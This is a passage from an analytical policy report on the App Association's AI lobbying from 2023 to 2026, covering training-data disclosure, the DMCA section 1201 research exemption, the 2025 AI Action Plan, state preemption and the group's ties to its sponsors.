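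An outside evaluator can learn a lot from testing a model but may also need information about its training data. A model can score well because that data included the test questions, and an evaluator who cannot check this may mistake memorisation for ability. Knowing that the data included few elderly patients would also tell the evaluator where to test more carefully. ACT seemed to recognise this elsewhere in the March letter, where it again asked agencies to examine where data comes from, which would be hard to do without information from developers.

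A developer could disclose its training data without publishing the whole dataset. It could publish a summary, or show the details in confidence to a regulator or auditor, and so keep most of its trade secrets. ACT's October wording allows for this. ACT's members might benefit from such disclosure, since a firm worried about hidden open-source code would like to know which code its AI assistant was trained on. A blanket refusal to disclose mainly suits companies that train models. These include Amazon and Apple, which both sponsor ACT, but also any small firm that has built a valuable dataset of its own.

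### The dispute over research on generative AI

In 2024 ACT opposed a proposal to give outside researchers more legal protection. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans people from bypassing technical barriers that control access to copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. One petitioner asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. Supporters, including academics and the Hacking Policy Council, sought to extend it to research on AI "trustworthiness" in general.

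The U.S. Copyright Office lists ACT among the opponents in comments due in February 2024. ACT's president, Reed, sat on the panel at the office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024) that April. ACT's brief to Congress suggests a motive, crediting the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on hacking with helping software businesses grow and asking Congress to oppose anything that would weaken copyright protection for software.

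According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), supporters argued that the research was fair use because it aimed to find and correct flaws, concerned mostly functional code, and would produce published findings that did not compete with the AI systems. Groups representing film, music and other copyright owners replied that the exemption was far too broad because it was not limited to noncommercial users, might reach ordinary devices such as DVD players, and could expose creative works to misuse. The organisations that license copy protection for discs also questioned whether bypassing a model's safety controls gives anyone access to a copyrighted work.

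Perlmutter narrowed the proposal to generative AI services that people use online, and found that the research was probably lawful under copyright. She still recommended against an exemption, because the researchers' difficulties came from AI companies' control over their own services rather than from section 1201. Companies could limit use or threaten to close accounts, and an exemption would not stop them from doing either. She also doubted that most of the research involved the kind of bypassing that section 1201 forbids.

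Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that NTIA had supported an exemption similar to the existing one for security research. Perlmutter suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to deal with the problem. The final rule, which the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) published on 28 October, followed her recommendation. ACT got the result it wanted, but the decision offers little support for the idea that such research threatens copyright.

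ACT's opposition is in tension with its argument that testing can replace disclosure. A clinic can test an app it has bought, but independent researchers may need permission from the company they are examining. Evidence before the Copyright Office supported ACT's earlier point to NTIA that outsiders can find problems in open models. According to that evidence, independent researchers concentrated on Meta's open models because they could run them on their own computers without risking their accounts.

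## What did ACT ask of the Trump administration, and what did it get?

In January 2025 President Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan, and OSTP asked the public what the plan should contain. ACT replied on 14 March. As in 2023, it built its letter around its policy principles, but it added headings on technical standards and global trade and made far more concrete requests. It asked for new power lines and nuclear reactors, money for research, limits on some patent owners, and pressure on European regulators.

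### The March 2025 requests and the Action Plan

Data centres use a lot of electricity. ACT asked for federal agencies to have more authority over where interstate power lines run, and to use eminent domain (taking private land for public purposes) if necessary. It wanted faster approvals, tax incentives and loan guarantees for nuclear power, including small modular reactors, which companies hope to build largely in factories. It also wanted the federal government to stop states from imposing overly burdensome rules on data centres.

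The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), lists permitting reform and "Powering the AI Revolution" among its subjects. The administration took the direction ACT wanted on energy and construction, but it did not take up eminent domain.

These requests could affect small app developers. ACT (2026) later told the House Science Committee that a small software company once had to spend millions of dollars on servers and staff, but can now rent computing power for a few hundred dollars a month. If states hold up data centres, such a company may pay more or wait longer for AI tools. The argument is reasonable, but data centre owners benefit directly, while their small customers benefit only if lower costs reach them. ACT added that other electricity users should not bear a disproportionate share of the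 cost.

ACT's March letter objected to state rules on data centres but made no general request to override state AI laws. The administration took steps on state AI rules that the letter had not asked for. It told the White House budget office to work with agencies so that they consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding money, according to Route Fifty's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets states with 'burdensome' regulations* (2025). Agencies could limit an award if the state's AI rules might make the award less effective. The administration also said that it should not interfere with "prudent" state laws.

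ACT also asked for $2.25 billion over six years for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time, data and models. The National Science Foundation launched it in 2024 as a two-year pilot, and technology companies donated much of the computing. ACT warned that these donations would run out. Federal money would keep the programme going, and some of the donors would presumably become paid suppliers.

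In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025), the administration promised to build a "lean and sustainable" capability to run NAIRR and to find more corporate partners, but it did not commit to ACT's figure of $2.25 billion. The programme has since supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*. In July 2026, ACT (2026) was still asking Congress for long-term funding and citing the same figure.

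ACT's longest request was about the patents it had raised with NIST, which cover inventions that a technical standard such as Wi-Fi requires. Owners of these "standard-essential" patents usually promise to license them on fair terms, but ACT says some then overcharge or refuse to license certain companies. It asked the administration to:

- restrict foreign patent owners' ability to get foreign courts to block American companies' products, and press other governments to stop their courts from allowing it;
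- make it harder for foreign owners to win import bans from the US International Trade Commission;
- defend the Supreme Court's *eBay* decision, which ended the presumption that a patent owner who wins in court should get an order stopping the infringement.

On trade, ACT wanted the government to "aggressively safeguard" American companies' access to foreign markets. It named the European Union's AI Act as a threat, along with the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant online platforms. It also asked for export controls against adversaries, free movement of data across borders, and AI provisions in trade agreements.

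The plan covered export controls, sales of American AI to allies and leadership in international bodies, but none of its headings concerned patents or the Digital Markets Act. ACT didn't get what it wanted outside the plan either. When the administration released details of a trade deal with the EU, ACT called it a "missed opportunity", and it later complained that the new head of the patent office had made the patent system less certain for small businesses.

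ACT's president, Morgan Reed, nevertheless welcomed the Action Plan as "an important step forward". In its response, ACT praised the plan's support for scientific datasets, secure design and worker training, but did not mention power lines, nuclear power or patents. It also asked the administration to combine deregulation with "clear commitments to scalable AI oversight", especially for high-risk uses. This request was consistent with what ACT had told the previous administration.

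### Did ACT influence the plan?

The White House published more than 10,000 comments on the plan. Many companies wanted faster permits and more electricity, so the administration would probably have included both even if ACT had never written. An unusual idea or phrase from ACT's letter appearing in the plan would be better evidence of influence. ACT's most distinctive requests were about patents, and the administration left them out.

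The Developers Alliance (2025), which also represents app developers, wrote on the same day. Its requests included federal support for education and training, which the plan also covered. If credit were based on how many requests matched the plan, the Alliance could claim as much as ACT, and so could thousands of other commenters. The Alliance and ACT used the same words to let the government reuse their text without attribution, which suggests that the wording came from the government's instructions. If an official copied a sentence, outsiders might not know whose it was.

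### How ACT changed its wording

In July 2023 ACT asked for AI to meet recognised standards of "safety, efficacy, and equity". In March 2025 it removed equity from that phrase, writing "safety, and efficacy", and shortened "safe, efficacious, and equitable" to "safe and efficacious".

ACT dropped its separate principle on ethics, along with its requests for data from across social groups and for laws to protect sensitive information that AI tools reveal about their users. Consistency with human rights conventions remained only in the attached roles framework, as one of developers' duties.

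ACT had described "the bias inherent in all data, as well as errors" as one of the more pressing issues with machine learning. In March 2025 it changed this description to "the errors in datasets used for AI innovation", but it kept the heading "Data Bias" and still asked regulators to make sure that bias does not harm people, including through unlawful discrimination.

By October 2025 ACT had restored the original sentence about inherent bias, but it asked for less. It wanted a review of existing laws to check that they dealt with bias without duplicating each other, and it wanted agencies to concentrate on "demonstrated harms". The letter still referred only to safety and efficacy, but the attached roles framework again required developers to prioritise equity from the earliest stages of design. That attachment may be an older text, because it has British spelling and ACT has a UK English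 version of the framework dated May 2024. The version ACT sent to the Commerce Department a month later kept "bias" but again omitted "equity". ACT did not explain any of these changes in the filings.

### Filings after the Action Plan

The Action Plan instructed OSTP to ask which federal regulations hinder AI, as Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* notes. ACT responded in October 2025, recommending that agencies use waivers, pilot programmes and conditional approvals so companies could introduce AI products under existing safety rules. It repeated its patent requests almost word for word but no longer named the two European laws.

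ACT mostly asked OSTP to identify the rules that OSTP had asked the public to identify. It said OSTP "should identify" rules that limit affordable computing, rules that keep agencies out of standards work, and provisions that create uncertainty about intellectual property. ACT says it has thousands of members, but it did not describe a small firm that had lost a contract because of a particular regulation, which would have been useful evidence.

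In November, ACT (2025) commented on a programme that the Commerce Department's trade office was designing to help groups of American companies export complete packages of AI technology, from computing infrastructure to applications. ACT worried that only hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, would qualify. It asked the office to judge whether a group as a whole could supply the full package, so that a small firm could join with a single component, such as an accessibility tool or a data-labelling system. It also wanted export support for modest projects in fields like health and agriculture, and simpler paperwork for small exporters.

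Congress was also considering how to turn the Action Plan into law. A hearing for that purpose took place on 14 January 2026, with OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, as the only witness. Dufault wrote about the hearing on ACT's behalf in *Letter to the House Science, Space, and Technology Subcommittee*. Over the following months, ACT's letters to Congress focused increasingly on the states.

### State AI laws and the most powerful models

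In November 2025, after a draft executive order on state AI laws became public, ACT (2025) asked Congress for "a single federal standard." Trump issued an order the next month. ACT (2025) shared his objection to a patchwork of state laws, but Reed said a long court fight over whether the order was constitutional would be no better, and he again asked Congress to act.

In March 2026, ACT proposed to a Senate subcommittee that federal law override conflicting state AI requirements and that state attorneys general enforce the federal rules (ACT, 2026). Later that month, it welcomed a White House framework that asked Congress to override state laws. By July, ACT wanted a "minimally burdensome" federal standard to replace the whole patchwork of state laws.

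ACT has a good case for uniform rules. If the ten-person firm whose app ranks patients' messages sold it in 20 states, it might need legal advice on 20 sets of requirements. A large competitor could spread that cost over many more customers. Reed's figure of more than 1,400 state proposals overstates the problem, since legislatures reject or abandon many bills. ACT also cites its own survey, which found that only half of European startups actively used AI, compared with 62 percent of small American technology firms. ACT blames regulation for the gap, but differences in funding or in the firms surveyed could also explain some of it.

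A strict federal law would end the patchwork just as well as a light one, so the argument for one set of rules does not show that they should be "minimally burdensome." For that, ACT relies on its view that existing laws already cover most harmful conduct.

In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general signed a letter opposing federal override, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). ACT's proposal would keep them as enforcers, but their states would lose the power to respond first when a new kind of harm appeared. Losing that power matters more if Congress is slow, and Reed himself complains that it is.

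ACT has also opposed compulsory government review of foundation models before release. In ACT's *The New York Times Reporting of the White House’s Interest*, a statement from the spring of 2026, Reed accepted that the Food and Drug Administration should review AI apps sold as medical devices. But he said that similar review of general models would add cost and delay for everyone building on them "without adding any safety benefits".

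A regulator can test a medical app for its stated purpose, while a general model has countless uses, so there is a reason to treat them differently. But some dangers come from the model itself. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, reviewing a clinic's app would not reduce that risk. ACT's position is also hard to reconcile with its principle that whoever can best reduce a risk should be responsible for it, because ACT accepts compulsory review for some of its members' products but rejects it for the models those products are built on.

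On 2 June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process through which developers of the most advanced models could work with the government before wider release. ACT was relieved that the process was voluntary but warned that it could become compulsory in practice if government buyers or business partners came to expect participation. ACT had the same fear about NIST's risk framework earlier.

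Congress has not passed the law ACT wants. A draft Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In its July letter, ACT did not mention this draft but endorsed three other bills, which would study the problems of small AI businesses, expand AI education and make international standards meetings more accessible to small firms.

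The FRONTIER Act, another bill from the summer of 2026, would require transparency and independent assessments from developers that spend heavily on AI research. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presented this as a way to spare smaller companies. No ACT statement on the bill has surfaced, although ACT says it exists to address questions like how the bill would affect small developers. By December a revised version would have left stronger state laws in force, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Technology companies had also lost fights over state AI laws in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

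### Whose interests do the requests serve?

In its export filing, ACT asked the government not to design a programme around the largest cloud companies, which include Amazon, one of its sponsors. This is good evidence that ACT does not simply repeat its sponsors' views. Its request for a single set of AI rules reveals little about sponsor influence, because such rules would help small and large firms alike. Its positions on patents and the Digital Markets Act are a better test, because Apple has so much at stake in both.

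ACT members that make connected devices may need licences for Wi-Fi or mobile technology, so they face a real risk of a patent dispute they cannot afford. The risk is smaller for firms that only write software, because the phone's manufacturer normally deals with those patents. Apple, which sells phones around the world, has far more to gain from limits on foreign court orders.

ACT also told the trade office that a royalty should reflect the value of the invention and not later uses of the smallest component that contains it. A 1 percent royalty, for example, comes to 20 cents on a $20 chip but $10 on a $1,000 phone. At the higher rate, a phone maker would pay $980 million more for every 100 million phones it sold.

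Patent owners reply that they need the threat of a sales ban. Without it, a wealthy manufacturer could use an invention for years, knowing that a court would at worst make it pay what it should have paid at the start. A small inventor would find it especially hard to wait that long.

ACT's best answer is that future AI standards might apply to software, which would expose many more of its members. In March 2025 it wrote about preventing such abuse from spreading to AI. In October it said that AI standards "are being undermined" already, but gave no example. ACT asks regulators for evidence of harm before they put new duties on AI developers, and it should provide the same kind of evidence when it asks for new limits on patent owners.

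ACT has a harder case to make against the Digital Markets Act, which requires Apple to allow other app stores on its phones and to let developers direct customers to offers elsewhere. ACT argues that these requirements create security and privacy risks that hurt small app companies most, presumably because customers who have never heard of a developer rely on the store's reputation. It also says the existing stores give developers low overheads and easy access to customers. It says the law will weaken American platforms and help Chinese-owned rivals that the law doesn't cover, though the law does cover ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

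The European Commission thinks the same rules benefit developers. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for preventing them from freely telling customers about cheaper offers outside its store. A developer who sells a $10 subscription through the App Store pays Apple between $1.50 and $3, and might keep much of that by selling directly. Some small developers will think the store is worth the price, but the law gives them a choice. ACT asked the US government to oppose the law, and its March letter did not explain what it had to do with AI. Krista Brown told Gizmodo that ACT takes positions that hurt developers and suit Apple, and her charge is more persuasive here than anywhere else in the AI filings.

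In its own letter about the Action Plan, the Developers Alliance said that developers needed, "first and foremost", a single privacy law, and it wanted a federal one that would override the states' "radical" rules. It also wanted a unified federal approach to the most powerful models, with states free to deal with specific risks from consumer apps. Its main example of a bad law was Colorado's, which would require companies to assess their AI for discrimination every year even if nobody had complained. It did not mention patents, the Digital Markets Act or energy.

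The letter was only three pages long, so its omission of patents and app stores does not prove that developers are indifferent to them. The Alliance is also not a neutral judge of ACT, since the two groups campaigned together against a California antitrust bill in April 2026 (ACT, 2026). But both groups want regulators to start from existing law and Congress to replace the states' privacy laws with a single one. ACT might well have made those requests without Apple's money, but it would have been less likely to make its request on the Digital Markets Act.
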